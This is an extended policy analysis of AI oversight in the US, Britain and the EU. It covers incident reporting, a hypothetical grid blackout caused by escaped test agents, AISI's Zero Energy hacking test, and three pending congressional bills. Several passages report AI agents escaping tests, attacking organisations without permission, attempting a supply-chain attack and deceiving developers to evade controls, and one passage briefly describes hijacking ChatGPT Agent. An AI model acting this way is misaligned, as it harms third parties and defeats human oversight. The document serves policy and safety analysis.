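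The board could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate. Some of its members worked for firms that competed with the ones under review. It also had no permanent footing in law, since no statute established it. On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies, at the time, and the inquiry stopped.

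An AI accident board would have to be more selective than the NTSB, because AI can easily cause large numbers of incidents. OpenAI alone had more than 100 organisations to notify. The board could investigate a few serious cases itself and look for patterns in companies' reports of the others. It would also need people who can read millions of lines of agent records, and those people are scarce. CAISI and the national laboratories could lend some, provided neither had approved the model involved.

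### The Energy Department in an emergency

DOE fills one of its two established emergency roles through the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, which the NNSA runs with specialists from the weapons laboratories and elsewhere. They can search a city for a hidden nuclear device, help to disable it, measure radiation from the air and advise doctors treating exposed patients. If somebody used an AI model to help build a radiological weapon, the team would respond to the weapon. The FBI would be responsible for finding out what information the user had obtained from the model, perhaps with help from the NNSA scientists who test models.

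DOE also leads the federal response when a disaster interrupts supplies of electricity or fuel. Utilities make the repairs, while DOE staff collect their reports, tell the White House and other agencies how bad the damage is, and help move crews and equipment where they are needed.

The energy secretary has some emergency powers over the electricity supply. Under the Federal Power Act, the secretary can order a power plant to keep running during a shortage. If the president declares a "grid security emergency", the secretary can also issue emergency orders lasting up to 15 days to any owner, operator or user of critical electric infrastructure. For a cyberattack, the act defines such an emergency as a "malicious act using electronic communication". Congress wrote this definition in 2015 with hostile governments and criminals in mind, and lawyers could dispute whether it covers an attack that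 no human wanted.

### A blackout, hour by hour

Suppose Congress has passed no new law by February 2027, when a California developer with yearly revenue of $2 billion is testing an unreleased frontier model on rented servers in another state. Agents escape from the test, get into a utility's network and disrupt the regional grid. About 1.5 million people lose power for up to 30 hours, and the total cost is $1.2 billion.

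| Time | What happens | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | The power fails | |
| By 3 p.m. | The utility files an emergency report, because it has lost a large amount of load | DOE |
| 4 p.m. | Its engineers find that someone has tampered with its control computers | The industry's information-sharing centre and CISA, by 5 p.m. |
| 8 p.m. | The FBI traces the attack to the rented servers | |
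| 10 p.m. | The developer realises that its own agents are responsible | |
| Wednesday, 10 p.m. | California's 24-hour limit, if it applies | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| Friday, 4 p.m. | The utility's 72-hour limit, if CISA's rule is in force | CISA |
| Friday, 10 p.m. | New York's 72-hour limit, if its law applies | The Department of Financial Services |
| Wednesday, two weeks later | California's 15-day limit, if it applies | The Office of Emergency Services |

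In the first eight hours, only the utility is legally required to report. DOE learns of the power outage within an hour, but it has no way of knowing that an AI model is involved.

The developer's report could also arrive later than the table shows, because the developer may not know immediately that it was responsible. In July, eight days passed between Hugging Face shutting the agents out and OpenAI publicly confirming that they were its own. If this developer took eight days to realise that it was responsible, its report to California could arrive 23 days after the blackout.

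#### Whether the developer has to report at all

A $1.2 billion accident may not pass California's $1 billion threshold, because the law counts only damage to or loss of property. Suppose the costs break down as follows.

| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Damaged equipment at the utility and in factories | $250 million |
| Spoiled food, medicine and other goods | $100 million |
| Lost sales, wages and production | $850 million |
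| Total | $1,200 million |

Only $350 million of this is clearly property. The developer could argue that a day's lost sales are not property, and the state could reply that the law includes "intangible property". Either way, nobody would know the figures in the first week.

The developer would still have to report if the loss of control had killed or injured someone. Death or injury is very likely in a blackout of this size, since people fall on dark stairs and home medical equipment fails. It is odd that a single injury could require a report when $1.2 billion in losses could not. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same argument would arise there.

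#### Who can get the logs

The developer's logs matter most, because they show what the agents did before they reached the utility and what the staff knew. The FBI could probably get a search warrant that night, since somebody had plainly tampered with the utility's computers and the tampering had been traced to identifiable servers. A judge can issue a warrant without first deciding who is guilty. The cloud company could also hand over some records voluntarily if it believed that lives were in danger.

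State attorneys general can send subpoenas, but a company can contest them for weeks. DOE can inspect what happened at the utility but has no comparable authority over the developer, and CAISI would have to ask the developer for information. The FBI would therefore hold the evidence, and it might have to borrow experts from CAISI or a national laboratory to understand it. During a criminal investigation, the FBI would have good reasons not to share its findings with engineers at other AI companies.

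#### Who can order a shutdown

A private company could probably shut the agents down fastest. The cloud company could cut off the rented servers under its contract with the developer, or the developer could stop the test once it understood what was happening. Either step would work only if the agents had not copied their software elsewhere.

No federal official has clear authority to order a developer to switch off a model, so the officials in this case would have to improvise. Members of Congress have proposed creating such a power.

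- The Commerce Department could send an export-control letter, as it did to Anthropic in June. But that letter restricted foreigners' access. A developer could exclude its foreign staff and keep an unreleased model running at home.
- The energy secretary could issue an emergency order if the president declared a grid security emergency. A data centre that draws power from the grid is arguably a "user" of critical infrastructure, so the secretary might try to have it disconnected. This would be a drastic and untested use of the law, and it would cut off everybody else who rented computers in the same building.
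- A state attorney general could ask a judge for a temporary order. Florida's attorney general has already asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless outsiders oversee it (Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). A judge can act within a day in an emergency, but would need evidence that the danger was continuing.
- The FBI could ask a judge for permission to delete the agents' software from other people's computers. It has removed criminals' programs from hundreds of infected machines in this way.

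All four depend on officials first identifying the company behind the model, and none would reach a copy running on a server in a country that refused to help.

#### Who pays

At first the victims and their insurers would pay. Shops would claim for spoiled food and factories for broken machines, and the utility might ask its state regulator to let it recover repair costs through higher bills. Customers usually cannot sue a utility over an ordinary outage because the terms of service limit its liability.

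The property owners and their insurers could then sue the developer for negligence. After the events of 2026, the company would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an escape. But American courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses from a negligent stranger when nothing of theirs was physically damaged. A restaurant could claim for spoiled meat but probably not for lost business. Most of the $850 million in lost sales, wages and production would therefore go uncompensated, even if the developer were plainly at fault.

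That leaves up to $350 million, which a developer with revenue of $2 billion a year might be able to pay. If a start-up with $200 million in cash and insurance had caused the same blackout, the property owners would get at most 57 cents on the dollar. Nuclear plant owners have to contribute to a common fund for this situation, but AI developers do not.

Fines would add very little. California could fine the developer up to $1 million for failing to report, which is less than 0.1% of the damage. It could not fine the developer under SB 53 for the blackout itself unless the developer had also broken its published safety framework or lied about it. The attorney general could bring a nuisance or unfair-competition case like the one against OpenAI. A federal criminal charge would still require that someone had meant to break in.

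## The British and European bodies compared with the American one

CAISI, the American testing centre, has little money and cannot give orders. Britain has given its testers far more money but no regulatory power. The European Union has given its AI Office strong legal powers, but the office is only starting to use them. Britain and the EU give some idea of what money and legal power can each achieve alone.

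### A well-funded tester without legal powers

Britain founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article from September 2026, puts its annual budget at about £66 million (roughly $90 million). This fits Transformer's July estimate that AISI had almost six times CAISI's funding. AISI also had more than three times CAISI's staff. In October the British government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is about ten times what CAISI can spend this year, though Britain may spread it over several years. AISI's website lists more than £15 million in research grants.

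AISI sees models before release because developers agree to show them. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes voluntary agreements with both governments' testers, who looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and for security flaws in its products. AISI has since expanded its work with Google DeepMind and begun a partnership with Microsoft.

The same OpenAI account gives some reason to doubt that the American testers are less skilled. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The testers at first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but when they combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI agent itself, the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI's absence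 from the safety documents of summer 2026, where AISI appears repeatedly, is therefore only weak evidence that its testers are less skilled, and a smaller staff could also explain it.

AISI's larger advantage may be its access to ministers. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was already advising the prime minister on AI when Transformer compared the two bodies. In September she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The government's web page for AISI now lists it as part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, although AISI's own site still places it in the science department.

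AISI's directors can also write directly to the prime minister. They published one such letter, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), on 30 November. The same day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

AISI sends its technical findings to the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The two bodies worked closely on AISI's hardest test so far.

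### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI built the network with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its defences. The fictional company does secret commercial research and keeps its office, management and research accounts in separate systems.

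In the task described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model started on a computer that could reach the network, but the model had no login details. It had to take control of the research systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that Windows can sometimes accept in place of the real one. AISI gave the model only this goal and had not planted a weakness for it to find.

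| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

Another run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra's success was not a fluke. If the model's true success rate were *p*, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be *p*^12. At a rate of 78%, that chance is:

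0.78^12 ≈ 0.05

The result therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate below about 78% under these conditions. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish AISI's earlier and much easier network, but it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

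#### Conditions that limit the result

The most important limitation was that the testers had misconfigured a router, which let the models fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The models could then reach protected machines without first breaking into the ones that faced outwards. Zero Energy therefore measured what an intruder could do from inside the network, and provides little evidence of how easily the models could have got there. AISI plans to test attacks starting inside and outside the network separately.

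The other conditions also differed from a real attack.

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. An ordinary customer would have to get round them first.
- Automatic security software was running, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
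- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

AISI nevertheless called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is a reasonable description of the models' skill, since a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could have improved their performance. But it would poorly describe their chances against a company with alert defenders, where they could succeed much less often.

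Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that Zero Energy may be more secure than many of those networks.

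#### What AISI could do about it

AISI could publish the result under its own name, which CAISI has been unable to do with its assessments since June. On the same day the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which advised potential victims to repair serious flaws within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Haigh expected models that anyone can download to reach similar skill during 2027, because they trail the best closed models by four to six months. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, so companies cannot rely on those safeguards for protection, which makes a public warning especially valuable.

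The result also bears on OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other possibilities, the model can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy comes close to testing this ability. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had said that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

But public versions of both models were already available when AISI announced its findings. AISI could warn OpenAI and the government and rely on them to act, but it could not order OpenAI to withdraw the models, limit who used them or prove that the safeguards worked.

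#### When the testers have the accident

A government body can also cause the kind of incident it exists to prevent. Earlier in 2026, AISI compared two simulated networks by running seven models on them 122 times. It discovered that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or services it relies on.

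AISI disclosed the incident, investigated it and tightened security. It ran the Zero Energy tests with the internet switched off. That was a good response, but AISI was investigating itself. Britain's October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. A separate unit could examine AISI's mistakes as well as the companies'. An American laboratory that tested models' hacking skills would run the same risk and also need an outside investigator.

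### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the part of the AI Act that covers general-purpose models. All developers of these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also deal with the risk of large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control.

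The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can use them in stages.

1. It asks a developer for documents and other information, under Article 91.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, under Article 92.
3. It can require the developer to correct a problem, or restrict the model's access to the European market.
4. It can impose a fine.

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before its release. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

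The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The percentage takes over once a company's turnover passes €500 million:

€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The fine rises with turnover, unlike the flat daily minimum in S. 2938, the American bill that would have DOE test models.

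Developers based in California must follow the rules if they offer a general-purpose model in Europe. Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin explained in *ΕΕ* (2026), a Greek news report from Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, that the rules cover anyone who does so, and that foreign developers must appoint a representative in Europe. Companies can also be fined for refusing to provide information, misleading officials or obstructing an inspection.

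#### Four months of enforcement

The Commission assigned 38 more people to the AI Office as enforcement began. Some will have to read technical documents from American and Chinese developers, and the office also has to pursue the copyright and training-data practices of more than 30 companies. The staffing figure does not separate engineers from lawyers, so it is a poor guide to how many models the office could test.

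In late August the office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that some of the world's most advanced developers had received it. The other set went to the 30 or so companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the office.

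By mid-October the office was reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' attacks on other organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disputed whether the AI Act applied to these attacks. The Hugging Face attack is a difficult case because the Act is built around models on the European market, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

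In November the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. At that point it was still collecting information and had announced no fine or market ban against a frontier developer.

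Four months is too short to call this a failure, because a regulator that fined a company before establishing the facts would probably lose in court. But more time will not fix a weakness identified in an open letter summarised by Uuk. The strictest duties still depend largely on what developers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and they want the Commission to use its stronger powers if the answers are inadequate.

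Trade politics could make that harder. After European authorities fined Google $1 billion in July in a competition case, President Trump threatened the EU with substantial tariffs. A large fine for an American AI developer could bring a similar threat.

### The three bodies function by function

| Function | Britain's AISI | EU AI Office | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports | By agreement | Can demand documents and answers | By agreement |
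| Testing models | Frequent tests, by agreement | Can evaluate models by law | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, by agreement |
| Watching after release | Tests public models and companies' monitoring systems | Can ask how developers monitor models and investigate problems | Tests models when developers cooperate |
| Setting standards | Publishes methods and free testing tools | Enforces legal duties, with a voluntary code to help companies comply | Helps industry write voluntary standards |
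| Approving release | No power | No general licence, but can restrict or ban a model | No power |
| Investigating accidents | Has investigated its own, but cannot compel a company | Can question companies and their staff | Cannot compel a company |
| Imposing penalties | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | None |

AISI and CAISI look almost identical in this table because it compares their powers. Both work by consent, and they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July. The practical differences are that AISI can run more tests, publish the results and get a minister to read them.

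### How far the lessons carry over

Congress could most easily follow Britain's example by giving CAISI more money. A successful attack on the Zero Energy network cost $168 in computing, but designing, building and securing the network took five months. As models improve, testers must keep building harder networks, and CAISI would struggle to do that on $15 million a year. But more money alone would not make the White House listen. AISI has influence partly because the prime minister wants its advice, and a successor could lose interest. A law could give CAISI more lasting influence by requiring it to send its findings to named officials and allowing it to publish what is safe to disclose.

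Britain's success with voluntary access is weaker evidence for relying on it in the United States, because companies might reasonably be more guarded with officials in Washington than with AISI. AISI offers developers skilled testing and goodwill abroad, and it cannot punish them for what it finds. The American government regulates their main offices and data centres, and since June it has shown that it can take their products off the market.

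British ministers also have reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in AI credits for a national biosecurity programme, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The credits do not go to AISI, and there is no sign that they have made its tests more lenient, but they could make ministers slower to act on a bad result. DOE's Genesis Mission partnerships create a similar conflict of interest.

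Legal powers like Europe's would probably work better in the United States than in Europe. The AI Office's strongest threat is to bar a model from the European market, and a developer might release the model everywhere else. Most frontier developers have their staff, records and computers in the United States, where a court can directly enforce an order for evidence. Congress could also give an American regulator the power to act on a model that its developer was using only internally.

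A mistake by the American body would do more harm for the same reason. If the EU wrongly blocked a model, only Europeans would lose access to it, whereas a wrongful US order to stop an American developer's work on a model would keep it from everyone. An American law would therefore need short deadlines and a quick route of appeal, especially if officials could act before a model's release.

Neither Britain nor the EU has yet linked a large testing team to a regulator that can act on its results. In 2024, Belfield proposed that safety institutes test models and a regulator decide whether developers can release them. If the results were worrying, the regulator could require further tests, stronger safeguards or more training. The United States could build this system without putting the testers and the regulator in one agency, but the regulator would need a legal right to the testers' findings.

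## The bills before Congress in December 2026

The three leading bills on frontier AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to stop a dangerous model. S. 2938, the 2025 bill that would put testing in DOE, would not give DOE that power. The new bills differ mainly on who would test the models and whether a company would need permission before each release. None had passed by 4 December 2026, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

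### From the Great American AI Act to FRONTIER

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on 4 June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes its four parts, which cover frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The draft placed its heaviest safety duties on developers with yearly revenue of at least $500 million. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, while still letting them regulate how people use the models.

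Most of the opposition concerned that three-year freeze. Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter warning that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the rest of the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought the freeze made the draft harmful on balance.

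The draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees if filed as one bill, so its authors split it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The rules for frontier developers became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties.

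*Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, noted that the June draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The draft's list of reportable incidents also left out cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The July bill added this deception to the list and gave some duties to every developer of a frontier model.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, audits and incident reports. The revision would preserve state laws that protect the public better than the federal one. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte,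 the July bill's Republican co-author, has not formally joined the new version but is still in talks with Trahan.

### A legal footing for CAISI

The June draft also included the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, an older bipartisan proposal to write CAISI into law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the commerce secretary would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors.

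The secretary could then no longer abolish the centre without Congress. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, almost seven times what it can spend this year, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. But the secretary would choose the director, so this law alone would not have protected Collin Burns, whom the White House removed after four days. Making CAISI permanent would also not require developers to submit models to it; that requirement would need one of the larger bills.

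### FRONTIER: private auditors and emergency orders

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes the July bill, which divides developers into three tiers. Developers in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the tiers below them.

- Any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report on the abilities and risks of each new model, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
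- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It has to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly audit. It must also report catastrophic risks from models it uses only internally.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It has to retain an independent verification organisation, a private auditor that the government licenses, to assess its safety work continuously.

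A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent $8 billion on training but sold nothing would therefore stay in the lowest tier and face no audit, however capable its models were. A new under secretary for AI security could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them if smaller models became dangerous.

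The list of critical safety incidents from Trahan's office is broader than California's in one respect, because it includes loss of control even when no one is killed or hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under such a rule.

The auditor would judge whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is:

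0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

If the company can plausibly promise $20 billion of benefits, the model would pass the test easily. The company and its customers would receive most of those benefits, while other people might bear the damage. The test also depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure, so two honest auditors' estimates could differ by a factor of 100, and a developer would prefer to hire the more optimistic auditor. The bill would require GAO to report every year on whether the auditors were independent of the industry, which might expose that problem but would not prevent it.

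Supporters of private auditing say government cannot keep up with the technology. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argued in an endorsement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would work better than fixed rules. Competition would help most if auditors lost their licences after missing a serious danger, because otherwise they might compete by being lenient.

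#### How an emergency order would work

An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. The secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order could then last another 90 days, and the secretary would need fresh findings to renew it.

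Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to a federal court in Washington. Anthropic had none of these protections when Commerce restricted its models in June.

A company that defied an order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. The maximum for one violation lasting the full 45 days of a provisional order would be $450 million. Wilful violations would be crimes. The maximum for breaching the ordinary duties would be $1 million per violation per day.

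The July bill would also make this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not send another letter like the one to Anthropic on those grounds, but it could still send one for another reason, such as the risk that Chinese military intelligence would use the model. The bill would therefore only partly replace the current improvised system.

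Commerce would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, auditors' licences and which changes to a model count as substantial. Licensed auditors therefore could not start work until about six months after the bill became law, and probably later.

### MONITOR: a licence before release

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers of advanced models to get the regulator's approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

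The comparison is fair, since OpenAI already waited for officials before launching GPT-5.6. A statute would still be an improvement, because a company could find out which official decides and challenge a refusal in court. But it would also make a delay legally binding, so a slow regulator could do more harm.

MONITOR, like FRONTIER, relies on independent verification organisations to examine the models. In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that Congress had to make every company have them. The auditor's independence matters more with a licence than it does under FRONTIER, because officials with few testers of their own would have little but the auditor's report to base their approval on.

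### SAFE: evaluators, speed limits and liability

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three bills with formal support from both parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Jacobs's office, Maloy said developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Beyer was still asking experts to suggest changes.

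Government evaluators would work inside the companies, which is the most direct departure from FRONTIER and MONITOR. They would test each model before the company released it or began using it internally. Like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and unlike METR's staff at Anthropic, they would not need the company's invitation. The commerce secretary could block the release of any model that the evaluators found unacceptably dangerous or that failed the government's safety standards.

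The government would need many more skilled evaluators than it has now. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also start to see its problems the way its staff do, or hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies would reduce both risks, but each evaluator would know less about any one company.

#### Limits on growth

SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The bill would let CAISI require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

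Limits on inputs are easier to enforce. Suppose CAISI allowed the computation used to train a company's largest model to double every six months. A developer that had used 10^26 operations could use 4 × 10^26 a year later, and an inspector could verify the figure. But if better algorithms also made each operation twice as productive in that year, the model would improve as if the developer had used eight times the original computation.

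A limit on models' abilities would address that problem, but it needs an agreed way to measure them. A developer may also have already trained a dangerous model by the time it finds out that the model is over the limit. CAISI would probably have to limit both computing and abilities, and the rule on human oversight could cover a company that stayed within its computing limit while AI agents did nearly all of its research.

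Another House proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only gather information. It would have CAISI track how well AI systems research and develop new models by themselves, according to Rep. Whitesides's office. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. The two proposals are complementary because CAISI would need measurements like these before it could set a sensible limit.

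#### Liability for what a model does

Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. At present, a victim generally has to prove intent or carelessness. If SAFE removes that requirement, a victim such as Hugging Face would only have to prove that OpenAI's agents did the damage.

Owners of property damaged in the imagined blackout of February 2027 would then have a much simpler case. Businesses that lost only sales might still get nothing. The sponsors' announcement does not mention compulsory insurance or a common fund to pay victims if the developer is insolvent.

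#### Eighteen months

Almost immediately after SAFE became law, the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If the president signed the bill on 1 March 2027, the main rules would begin on 1 September 2028.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy less than eight months after the first success on the British AI Security Institute's easier simulated network. SAFE's delay is more than twice that long. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that AI agents could take control of the whole internet within six to 12 months. If he is even roughly right, the emergency power would be the only part of the law in force by then.

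Some delay is unavoidable because CAISI has to hire evaluators, obtain secure equipment and write standards that courts will uphold. The incident-reporting duty needs none of this preparation, so Congress could start it within weeks and phase in the rest.

### The three bills compared

The table uses the July text of FRONTIER. A dash means that neither Hashim and colleagues nor the SAFE sponsors' announcement gives details about that function.

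| Function | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports | Incidents from all frontier developers, and catastrophic risks from large ones | – | Incident reports |
| Testing models | Private auditors assess very large developers | Private auditors | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Watching after release | Auditors can see records at any time | – | – |
| Setting standards | Minimum contents for companies' safety frameworks, but no binding safety standards for models | – | Government safety standards that models must meet |
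| Approving release | No licence, but emergency orders | Approval needed before release | Commerce can block a release |
| Investigating accidents | No separate investigator | – | – |
| Imposing penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | – | Civil penalties, and liability to third parties |

All three bills, including FRONTIER as Trahan revised it in November, would leave stronger state laws in place. Of the topics in the table, the bills cover accidents least. An embedded evaluator might see an incident as it happened, but might also have cleared the model that caused it.

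### What the bills would give DOE

The July summary from Trahan's office gives DOE no task, and the SAFE sponsors' announcement does not mention the department. Neither document explains why the new regulator should be in Commerce. The most likely reason is that CAISI is already there.

Jacobs and Maloy's separate ATOMIC Act would still give DOE a role in testing AI for nuclear risks. If Congress passed both bills and DOE's specialists found that a model helped with warhead design, Commerce could block its release. The final texts would have to ensure that someone at Commerce had the clearance to read the finding.

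FRONTIER would make that harder. Auditors under the bill could subcontract specialised parts of an assessment, perhaps to a national laboratory, but would remain responsible for all of it. A private auditor whose staff had no access to Restricted Data would therefore have to vouch for the nuclear part of the assessment without being able to read it.

### Objections from industry, states and safety groups

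The technology industry mainly objects to letting stronger state laws survive. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding all state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers every kind of state AI law, so it is very little help in judging the cost of keeping three laws on frontier developers.

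The association's president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a debate on 1 December, warning that states could define AI products differently and that the cost would fall hardest on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a real problem for laws on chatbots or age checks, but it is less serious for frontier safety laws because California, New York and Illinois share their main definitions and place their heaviest duties on large companies. A developer can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one by reporting within 72 hours.

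A federal minimum would be harder for courts to apply, because they would have to decide whether a state law is stronger than the federal one. For example, a state might require reports within a day, but only from companies with revenue above $1 billion. That law would be stricter than the federal one for some developers and weaker for others.

At the same debate, the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia opposed freezing state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." But he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, leaving states to deal with subjects such as deepfakes and fraud. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections. Companies would then have little reason to fear the remaining differences.

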